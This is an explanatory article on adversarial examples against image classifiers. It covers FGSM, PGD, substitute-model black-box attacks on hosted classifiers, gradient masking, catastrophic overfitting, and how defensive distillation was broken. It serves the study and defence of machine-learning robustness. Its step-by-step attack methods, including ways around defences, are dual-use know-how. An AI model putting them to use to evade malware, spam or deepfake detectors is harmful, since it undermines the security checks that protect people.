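# Defences against adversarial examples and why many were broken

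## What are adversarial examples, and how are they found?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, an attacker changes thousands of pixel values in a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now labels it wrongly, often with high confidence. Researchers have been building defences for more than a decade, and other researchers have broken many of them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and defeated six completely and a seventh in part.

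Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, begins with attacks on linear classifiers, using spam filters as the running example, and with countermeasures proposed before 2010. Three papers from 2013 and 2014 supplied most of the current vocabulary and methods. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to get malicious PDF files past detectors, including neural networks, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which was published in 2013 but went online four years later. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the weakness in image-recognition networks and coined the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation, and an attack that needed much less computation, in *Explaining and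 Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. *Wild Patterns* credits the Biggio paper with the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear algorithms, but the digit experiment in that paper attacked a linear classifier, and its nonlinear targets were the PDF detectors.

### Distances and budgets

A classifier assigns the label $c(x)$ to an image $x$ whose true label is $c^*(x)$. Athalye and colleagues call a second image $x'$ an adversarial example if the distance $D(x, x')$ is small and $c(x') \neq c^*(x)$. A claim about robustness therefore means little unless it specifies how distance is measured and how small it must be.

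*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three commonly used distances. The perturbation is $\delta = x' - x$, and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ at all.
- $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

These distances can disagree badly. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three per pixel. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an $L_\infty$ of 0.031, an $L_0$ of 1,024 (counting pixels) and an $L_2$ of about 1.74. Turning only one black pixel white gives an $L_\infty$ of 1, an $L_0$ of 1 and an $L_2$ of about 1.73. $L_2$ is therefore almost the same for a faint change across the whole picture and a single conspicuous dot. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance perfectly measures what people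 perceive.

Most of the evidence on defences comes from three image sets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains small colour images of 3,072 values each, also in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, some as similar as two breeds of dog.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by the stated distance. On CIFAR-10 the common choice is an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, which lets every value move by up to eight brightness levels out of 255. Budgets on MNIST are far larger, 0.25 or 0.3, because its pixels are nearly all ink or blank and people can still read the digits easily after such a change. With a budget above 0.5, however, an attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in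 *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, a result that reflected a weak attack.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the attack, at a given budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, since a better attack might have fooled the model on more inputs. A lower bound requires a proof, an approach that Carlini and Wagner describe as sound but much harder to carry out.

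### What the attacker wants and knows

A threat model states what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. Biggio and colleagues already specified all three in their 2013 paper. In their PDF experiment, the attacker could only add keywords, because adding an object to a PDF is easy but removing one tends to corrupt the file. Limits on the attacker therefore need not be pixel distances. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get malicious files past a linear detector almost every time.

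An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker, which is harder. The difference matters most on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack can succeed just by changing the label from German shepherd to Doberman, so Athalye and colleagues attack ImageNet models with randomly chosen target labels. Untargeted attacks are harder to defend against, so a defence that claims to resist them is making the stronger claim.

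A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and the defence. If the defence makes random choices at test time, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or only a similar model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide black-box attacks by the information they use. Score-based attacks use the class scores that the model returns, while decision-based attacks use only the final label. Transfer-based attacks never query the model. Instead, the attacker works on a similar model, called a surrogate, and hopes the result carries over.

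Carlini and Wagner argue that it is both conservative and realistic to assume the attacker has the model's weights, since an attacker with only black-box access can train a substitute model and attack that.

### Following the gradient

A neural-network classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_k$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

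$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class $y$, so $L(x, y) = -\log p_y$. If that probability is 99%, the loss is about 0.01; if it is 1%, the loss is about 4.6. In training, an engineer computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(x, y)$. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, and the sign of each entry shows whether to raise or lower that value to increase the loss.

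Szegedy and colleagues used gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen label. They minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for that label, then searched over the weighting. That works but costs a full optimisation per image. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues fixes the budget in advance and takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

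Why the sign? Under an $L_\infty$ budget every value may move by up to ε, independently of the others. If the loss were a linear function of the input, the best the attacker could do would be to move every value the full distance in its own worst direction, however small its gradient entry. (For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label and subtracts the step.)

A linear classifier makes the effect easy to work out by hand. Suppose it computes a score $s = w \cdot x + b$ from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and answers "cat" when $s$ is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker wants to lower the score, so each value with a positive weight goes down by 8/255 and each value with a negative weight goes up by 8/255. Every one of these changes lowers the score by a trifling 0.0003. Together they lower it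 by

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

An image with a score of 0.5, which a logistic model would read as a 62% chance of a cat, drops to −0.46, or 39%. No pixel has changed visibly. (The sum ignores values that already sit at 0 or 1 and cannot move further.)

Suppose instead that someone picks the direction of each change by tossing a coin. The changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less. This is why models can tolerate random noise and still be easy to fool on purpose. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%.

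Goodfellow and colleagues showed that changing each of a linear model's $n$ input values by up to $\varepsilon$ can move its score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. The same budget $\varepsilon$ can therefore change the score more when the image has more input values. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because their designers make them close to linear so that they train easily. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, their one-step attack caused a deep network to misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

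It is less clear that linearity explains adversarial examples in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the underlying assumption that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in one region where the network behaves linearly. It found that they lay in different regions, and that the network was markedly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above is exact for a linear classifier but only approximate for a deep network. The approximation is good enough for attacks, but it gets worse the further the attacker moves from the original image.

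The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this on ImageNet and clipped the image back into the allowed range after every step. They also printed their adversarial images and photographed them with a phone, and many of the photographs still fooled the classifier. The version that Mądry and colleagues made standard is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It begins at a random point within the budget and then repeats

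$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region. For an $L_\infty$ budget the projection is simple: any value that has strayed more than ε from its original goes back to the edge of the range, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back to 0 or 1. The recipe has an ancestor in the PDF work, where Biggio and colleagues also stepped along a gradient and projected back whenever they exceeded their distance limit.

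Extra steps made the attack stronger when Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attack. The network's accuracy on clean images was 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

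To check whether PGD was getting stuck in poor solutions, they also restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images. The end points were far apart, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture is based on experiments on their own networks and assumes that the gradients can guide an attack. Biggio and colleagues had already found a case where gradients gave little guidance. Their neural-network PDF detectors looked much more robust than the other classifiers, because the output was so flat around most malicious files that the search stalled after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the search no longer stalled and far more files evaded detection. This was an early example of gradient masking, in which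 a model lacks gradients useful to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

### Transfer

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They made adversarial examples for one network and scaled up the perturbations. These examples fooled a network of a different size trained on the same half 98% of the time, and one trained on the other half 43% of the time. Random noise of the same size caused error rates under 3%. Without the scaling, the adversarial examples succeeded 26.2% and 5.9% of the time, respectively.

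Transferability makes attacks practical without access to the model. Biggio and colleagues trained a surrogate on just 100 PDF files, labelled by querying the target, and their attacks worked nearly as well as those made with full knowledge of the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the approach to commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

Researchers have not fully settled why adversarial examples transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation whose direction fools one model also fools the others. They found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), as summarised in the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods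 in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), instead attribute transfer to the data, from which models learn features that predict the label well but that small changes can flip. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) built a set of 240,000 perturbed images partly to find out whether such attacks exploit one detector's quirks or something that detectors share.

Transfer is also unreliable. The same survey reports that targeted examples rarely make another model predict the target label. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a finding by Katzir and Elovici that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example will transfer. A stronger white-box attack can also transfer worse than a weaker one. In the tests of Wang and colleagues, a plain iterative attack fooled the network it was built on 99.6%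 of the time but a second network, VGG-16, only 36.5% of the time. The one-step attack fooled them 49.2% and 54.6% of the time, respectively. Attacks designed for transfer do much better, with one fooling VGG-16 87.8% of the time.

A defence tested only with transfer attacks can look stronger than it is. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy against a seven-step PGD attack run directly on it, 64.2% against examples made on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% against examples made on a copy with ordinary training.

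### What a defender can do

A defender can change how the model is trained, most directly through adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and trains the model on them. The defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and alter or randomise the input first, hoping to destroy the perturbation while preserving the image. A third option is to add a detector that tries to reject suspicious inputs before anyone acts on the label.

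A defender can also try to prove that no perturbation within a stated size changes the prediction. Szegedy and colleagues sketched a way to start, which is to calculate the most that each layer of a network can stretch a perturbation and multiply the results. A small enough product would rule out adversarial examples. For the ImageNet network they examined, the figures they give for its eight main layers multiply to roughly 790,000, which is too large to rule any out.

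## What is gradient masking, and why is it not robustness?

An attack that follows the gradient can fail either because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because one exists and the gradient does not lead to it. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, use the term gradient masking for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example and so has no gradient to follow. Such a model is hard to attack directly, but adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of it often work on it too. Papernot and colleagues argue that gradient masking in general hides the directions in which a model is sensitive without making the model less sensitive in them, so an attacker can still find those directions by other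 means.

Suppose a classifier takes a single number as its input, uses that number as its score, and outputs "cat" when the score is 0.55 or more and "dog" otherwise. The defender now rounds the score to the nearest 0.1 before comparing it with the threshold, so an input of 0.52 becomes 0.5 ("dog") and an input of 0.56 becomes 0.6 ("cat"). The gradient of the rounded score is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. An attacker who starts at 0.52 and steps along the gradient therefore stays at 0.52, although adding 0.04 would change the output to "cat".

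Rounding does not change any of the classifier's decisions here, because a score rounds to 0.6 or more exactly when it is at least 0.55 (if 0.55 itself rounds up). The adversarial examples are therefore the same. The attacker can ignore the rounding, follow the original slope from 0.52 to 0.56, and submit the result. Trying a few nearby values would also work. With thousands of pixel values, though, blind search takes many more attempts, and an attacker who cannot see inside the model does not have the original slope to follow.

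### Attacking a copy

Papernot and colleagues get around this by training a surrogate, which they call a substitute, to copy the target. Their attacker sees only the labels the target outputs and has none of its training data. The attack on a classifier of handwritten digits runs as follows.

1. The attacker collects a few suitable images and asks the target to label them. In one experiment the researchers wrote 100 digits on a laptop trackpad.
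2. The attacker trains a network of their own on these labels.
3. The attacker moves each image a small step in a direction that changes the copy's output. If the target labelled the image $y$ and $F_y$ is the copy's output for that label, the new image is $x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F_y(x))$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The target labels the new images, and the attacker retrains the copy on the enlarged set.
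4. After several rounds, the attacker runs the fast gradient sign method on the copy and submits the resulting images to the target.

The third step matters because the labels have to show where the target's decisions change. When the researchers queried the target with random noise instead, the copies failed to learn. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Extending only a random sample of the images in later rounds cuts the queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600.

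The same procedure defeats the rounded classifier, which labels 0.3 and 0.5 as dog and 0.6 and 0.8 as cat. These labels show where the boundary lies. The copy, a smooth logistic curve fitted to the four points, rises everywhere, so it supplies the slope that the defender removed. A step of 0.04 up that slope moves the input from 0.52 to 0.56.

The researchers tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier for them without revealing how. The classifier was 94.97% accurate. The copy built from the trackpad digits was only 67.00% accurate, yet 78.72% of the adversarial images made on it fooled the service at a budget of 0.3. With a copy built from 150 MNIST test images, the rate was 84.24%. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of such images after 800 queries. These rates include the few digits that the services would have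 misclassified anyway, and the Amazon model was a logistic regression, which is especially easy to fool. Still, the copy evidently does not have to classify well, as long as its boundary is roughly where the target's is.

### Infinitesimal and finite perturbations

Papernot and colleagues then defended MNIST networks by training them on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method, with a budget of either 0.15 or 0.3. They attacked each network with the same one-step method, both directly and through a substitute model. The last three columns give the share of attacks that succeeded.

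| Training ε | Attack ε | Made on the copy, used on the target | Made on the target, used on the target | Made on the copy, used on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 38.54% | 10.12% | 94.91% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 71.25% | 43.29% | 99.75% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.31% | 0.91% | 93.55% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 10.30% | 29.56% | 99.48% |

Against the network trained at 0.15, the transferred attack succeeded 71.25% of the time at a budget of 0.4, compared with 43.29% for the direct attack. An attacker who has the weights can always ignore them and transfer an attack from a copy, so full access should never make an attack weaker. The direct attack did worse because the network's own gradient was a poor guide. Training at 0.3 removed most of this effect, and the transferred attack succeeded only 10.30% of the time.

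A gradient describes how the loss responds to an infinitesimal change in the image, but an attacker can make a finite change. Training can flatten or bend the loss very near each image and still leave the decision boundary close enough for the attacker to cross. Papernot and colleagues conclude that robustness to infinitesimal perturbations alone is gradient masking, which an attacker can evade by crafting adversarial examples on a substitute model and transferring them. They also conclude that robustness to larger, finite perturbations blocks these transferred attacks. Networks trained with defensive distillation fitted this pattern, since transferred attacks succeeded where direct ones failed.

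The table supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Neither network had trained for a budget as large as 0.4, so the 71.25% does not refute any claim about robustness at 0.15. The evidence of masking is that the weaker attacker did better than the stronger one. Every attack in the table takes a single step, so the 0.91% in the third row does not prove that the network would resist an attack with many steps.

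### Masking learned by accident

Nobody designed those networks to hide their gradients. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain how ordinary training can produce the effect. Adversarial training tries to find weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the worst loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, and the cheapest approximation is one step of the fast gradient sign method. That step depends on the network's own gradient, so changing the weights changes the attack as well as the response to it. The training loss can therefore become small in two ways. The network may become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget causes a high loss. Or its loss surface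 may become so curved around each image that a single step no longer finds the harmful perturbations:

$$L_\theta(x_{\text{one-step}},\, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum and found signs of it in an existing ImageNet network. Kurakin and others had trained the network, an Inception v3, on a one-step attack that moves each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. An undefended Inception v3 misclassified 69.6% of images under this attack at a budget of 16/256. The adversarially trained network gave the following results.

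| Attack at a budget of 16/256 | Images misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 26.6% |
| One gradient step on an undefended Inception v4, then transferred | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 58.3% |
| Random step of half the budget, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

The network looked almost immune when tested with the attack it had trained on. But a random step away from the original image, followed by one gradient step, raised its error rate to 64.8%, more than two gradient steps did. Close to the images, then, the gradient was a worse guide for an attacker than a random direction. Rounding masks a gradient by making it zero, but this network's gradients were larger on average than the undefended network's (0.17 compared with 0.10) and pointed the wrong way.

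One-step adversarial examples made on the defended network fooled the undefended Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those made on an undefended Inception v3. If the network had merely become good at recognising strong adversarial examples, the examples made on it should have stayed strong against other models. Their lower success rate is further evidence that training had weakened the attack itself.

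As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot alter. For Inception v3, the highest error rate over their transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. White-box attacks with several steps, or with a random first step, worked about as well as before.

### Catastrophic overfitting

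One-step training remains attractive because it is fast. A ten-step attack needs ten gradient computations for every weight update, which makes training roughly ten times slower. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that one step could be enough if it started at a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they trained a network to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes. Seven-step PGD training took about 17 minutes to reach the same level with the same speed-up techniques.

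Small changes to the recipe eliminated its robustness. With the random start, the network classified 85.32% of clean images correctly and 44.01% after a strong PGD attack. When each step started from the unmodified image instead, clean accuracy was 85.18% and robust accuracy was 0.00%. Doubling the step size to 16/255 while keeping the random start also reduced robust accuracy to 0.00%. Clean accuracy does not reveal this failure, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to zero, even on the training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that the network overfits to the weak attack, not to the training data. Robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robust accuracy during long adversarial training, is a separate problem.

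Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a collapse in robustness during training. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. At the same time, accuracy against the one-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone monitoring only that attack would have thought the model had become much more robust. The paper also measures gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. A value of 1 means that the loss is close to linear there, in which case one step finds the worst perturbation. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, which means the gradient at the image was almost no guide to the gradient a short distance away.

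Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because it exposes the network to a greater variety of perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to perturbations that change every value by the full budget, and robust accuracy stayed at about 50%, the same as with ordinary PGD training. They argue that the random start instead helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Cutting the step from 8/255 to 7/255, with no randomness, gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start. The random start worked up to a budget of 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again.

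The collapse can occur even in a one-layer network with four filters, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced it to a single filter that had become an edge detector and amplified faint noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to any one filter. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises poor alignment. It prevented the collapse at every perturbation budget they tried but made training about three times slower.

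Warning signs appear before the collapse, but they are easy to miss. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the one-step attack lowers the loss it is supposed to raise. A few of these appear before the collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches instead of once per epoch. Between two consecutive copies, accuracy against ten-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. At finer resolution, the directions of the one-step attack and of PGD diverged for 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy fell. After the collapse, even an attack with several steps could overstate robustness. One network had 86% accuracy against three-step PGD, but ten-step PGD broke it.

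It is still unclear why the weights end up in this state. If it is the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues describe, training would be drawn to it because the training loss is small there. But when Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust running average of the weights to the collapsed network, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5% and ended no lower, while 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Pan concludes that the weights drift there because the loss hardly changes along the way. This explanation is incomplete because it assumes that the drift has no consistent direction, and Pan concedes that plain one-step training, the method used for these measurements, does not satisfy that assumption.

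One-step training does not always end in masking. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods on CIFAR-10 under identical conditions. The best one-step methods kept about 50% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong attacks. A PGD-trained network scored 50.5% and took well over twice as long to train. But one method, ELLE, averaged 50.7% against ten-step PGD and only 32.5% against AutoAttack, where the standard deviation over three runs was 25 percentage points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures. If that is what happened, ten-step PGD did not reveal the bad run, since ELLE's accuracy against that attack varied by only about 3.5 points.

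### Masking by design

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defence's design makes inevitable, as distinct from masking that a network learns. Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on obfuscated gradients, which they divide into three forms.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. They are caused by numerical instability, and by rounding and other operations without a usable derivative. A designer can also cause them unintentionally with differentiable operations whose gradient does not lead towards a higher loss overall. Attackers can get around them with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Ignoring the rounding in the one-value classifier was a simple case of this.

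Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random choices at test time, for example by transforming each image at random before classifying it. Each gradient is correct for the random choice that produced it, but the defence makes a new one when it classifies the finished adversarial example. Suppose raising a pixel's value increases the loss under 60% of the random choices and lowers it by the same amount under the rest. An attacker who uses the gradient from a single choice will move that pixel the wrong way 40% of the time. Averaging the gradient over many choices, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), recovers the right direction.

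Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that repeat a computation, feeding each output into the next round, as when a program repeatedly adjusts an image before classifying it. The loop is equivalent to an extremely deep network, so the gradient through it is a product with one factor per round. If each of 50 rounds shrinks the gradient to a tenth, it is scaled by $10^{-50}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and if each round multiplies it by ten, the result is too large to store. Athalye and colleagues search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so they don't need to differentiate through it. They describe these images with a new variable $z$ through a differentiable function $h(z)$, and follow the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to $z$.

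## Why did defensive distillation fail?

Defensive distillation is a training method that seemed, for a few months, to nearly solve the problem of adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that it cut the success rate of a strong attack on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45% and hardly changed clean accuracy. By July 2016, a slightly modified version of the same attack succeeded more than 96% of the time. The defence failed because it mostly hid the gradients that led to adversarial examples and left the examples themselves in place.

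### How the defence works

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. An engineer trains a large network, records the probabilities it gives for each training image, and trains a smaller network to reproduce them. These probabilities carry more information than a label alone. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1", from which the second network can learn that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size because they wanted to resist attacks rather than compress the network.

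The method depends on the softmax temperature $T$, a number that divides every logit before the softmax turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}$$

An ordinary classifier uses a temperature of $T = 1$. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal. With two classes whose logits differ by 2, the leading class gets 88% at $T = 1$ and only 52% at $T = 20$.

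1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at that temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the same images, using these probabilities as labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

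Ordinary labels demand a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, which Papernot and colleagues thought made networks overconfident. They expected the softer labels to produce a smoother function, one whose output changes little around each image. They backed this up with the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that shows how much each output probability changes with each input value. Its entries are

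$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{p_i}{T} \left( \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l p_l \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j} \right)$$

If the logits stay the same, raising $T$ makes these entries smaller, so the network should be less sensitive to small changes in the image.

Papernot and colleagues presented this as an intuition, not a proof. They also noted that a perfectly trained second network would reproduce the first network's outputs, since the training loss is lowest when the two match. Any extra robustness in the second network would have to come from imperfect training.

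### What the first tests found

These tests used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. It uses derivatives to find the pixels that most favour the target class over the others, sets them to a high value, and repeats. An attempt fails if the attack has changed 112 input values, about 14% of an MNIST image, without reaching the target class. Papernot and colleagues took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine wrong classes. The table gives the share of the 900 attempts per dataset that succeeded.

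| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation barely changed accuracy on clean inputs. At a temperature of 20, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

The row for temperature 1 shows that the protection came from the temperature. A network distilled at that temperature still learns from another network's probabilities, which was supposed to be the source of the benefit, yet the attack succeeded almost as often as before on MNIST and slightly more often on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues also tried fixed soft labels, with 0.9 for the correct class and a small constant for the others, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They took this as a sign that the information about similarities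 between classes mattered, but the network distilled at temperature 1 had that information too and was no better protected.

They then measured the gradients on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and reported that distillation shrank them by factors of more than $10^{30}$. At a temperature of 100, the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the images, compared with 8 images without distillation. The experiments ran in 32-bit arithmetic, which starts to lose precision below about $10^{-38}$ and has no positive number smaller than about $10^{-45}$, so many of those gradients were probably stored as exactly zero.

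Papernot and colleagues also estimated the minimum share of input values an attacker has to change, and found that the average rose from 1.55% to 14.08% on MNIST and from 0.39% to 2.57% on CIFAR-10. They made these estimates using JSMA, so the figures show how many values JSMA needed, and a better attack might need fewer. They did not expect a better attack, and argued that even an attacker who knew about the defence would have no clear way to adapt to it.

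### Where the argument fails

The Jacobian argument assumes fixed logits, but training changes them. The training loss depends on the logits only after they are divided by $T$, so the network needs logits 100 times as large to reach the same probability at a temperature of 100 as at a temperature of 1. Training pushes the network to produce these larger logits. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) checked this on MNIST and found that the mean $L_1$ norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at a temperature of 100.

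Setting the temperature back to 1 then removes the division and leaves the large logits. Papernot and colleagues' intuition was that the low sensitivity would persist after this step because the weights did not change, but they said this needed further formal analysis.

Two classes are enough to see what happens. Let $g$ be the gap between their logits. At temperature 1, the probability of the leading class and its slope with respect to the gap are

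$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dg} = p(1-p)$$

For an undefended network with a gap of 2, the probability is 88% and the slope is about 0.105. Suppose an idealised distilled network has logits exactly 100 times as large, so the gap is 200. During training, the softmax divides that gap by 100, which gives the same 88%. At test time there is no division, and the slope is about $10^{-87}$. The larger logits also respond 100 times as strongly to each pixel, but this raises the derivative with respect to the pixel only to the order of $10^{-85}$, which is rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

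Both networks predict the same class, since multiplying the gap between two logits by 100 does not change its sign. With more than two classes, multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one the largest. So the two networks label every image identically and have the same adversarial examples.

The distilled network has not become smooth either. Its probabilities are flat around most images and almost jump at the decision boundary. The gap is zero there, so the slope $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 in both networks. But as the attacker alters the image, the distilled network's gap changes 100 times as fast as the undistilled network's, so its probabilities at the boundary do too. The tests had measured gradients at ordinary test images, most of them in the flat part.

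### The first break

Carlini and Wagner published their attack in July 2016. They made three changes to JSMA. The main one was to divide the logits by $T$ before the softmax when computing derivatives:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z(x)/T\big)$$

In the two-class case, this turns the gap of 200 back into 2 and restores the slope of the softmax to 0.105. A white-box attacker already knows the temperature, so they need no new information. The modified attack also ranks pixels by the difference between their effects on the target class and on the other classes, whereas the original multiplied the two. It chooses pixels one at a time instead of in pairs, which is much faster.

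Against an MNIST network distilled at a temperature of 100, the modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. According to the original tests, an attack had to change about 14%. The attack also worked at other temperatures from 1 to 100.

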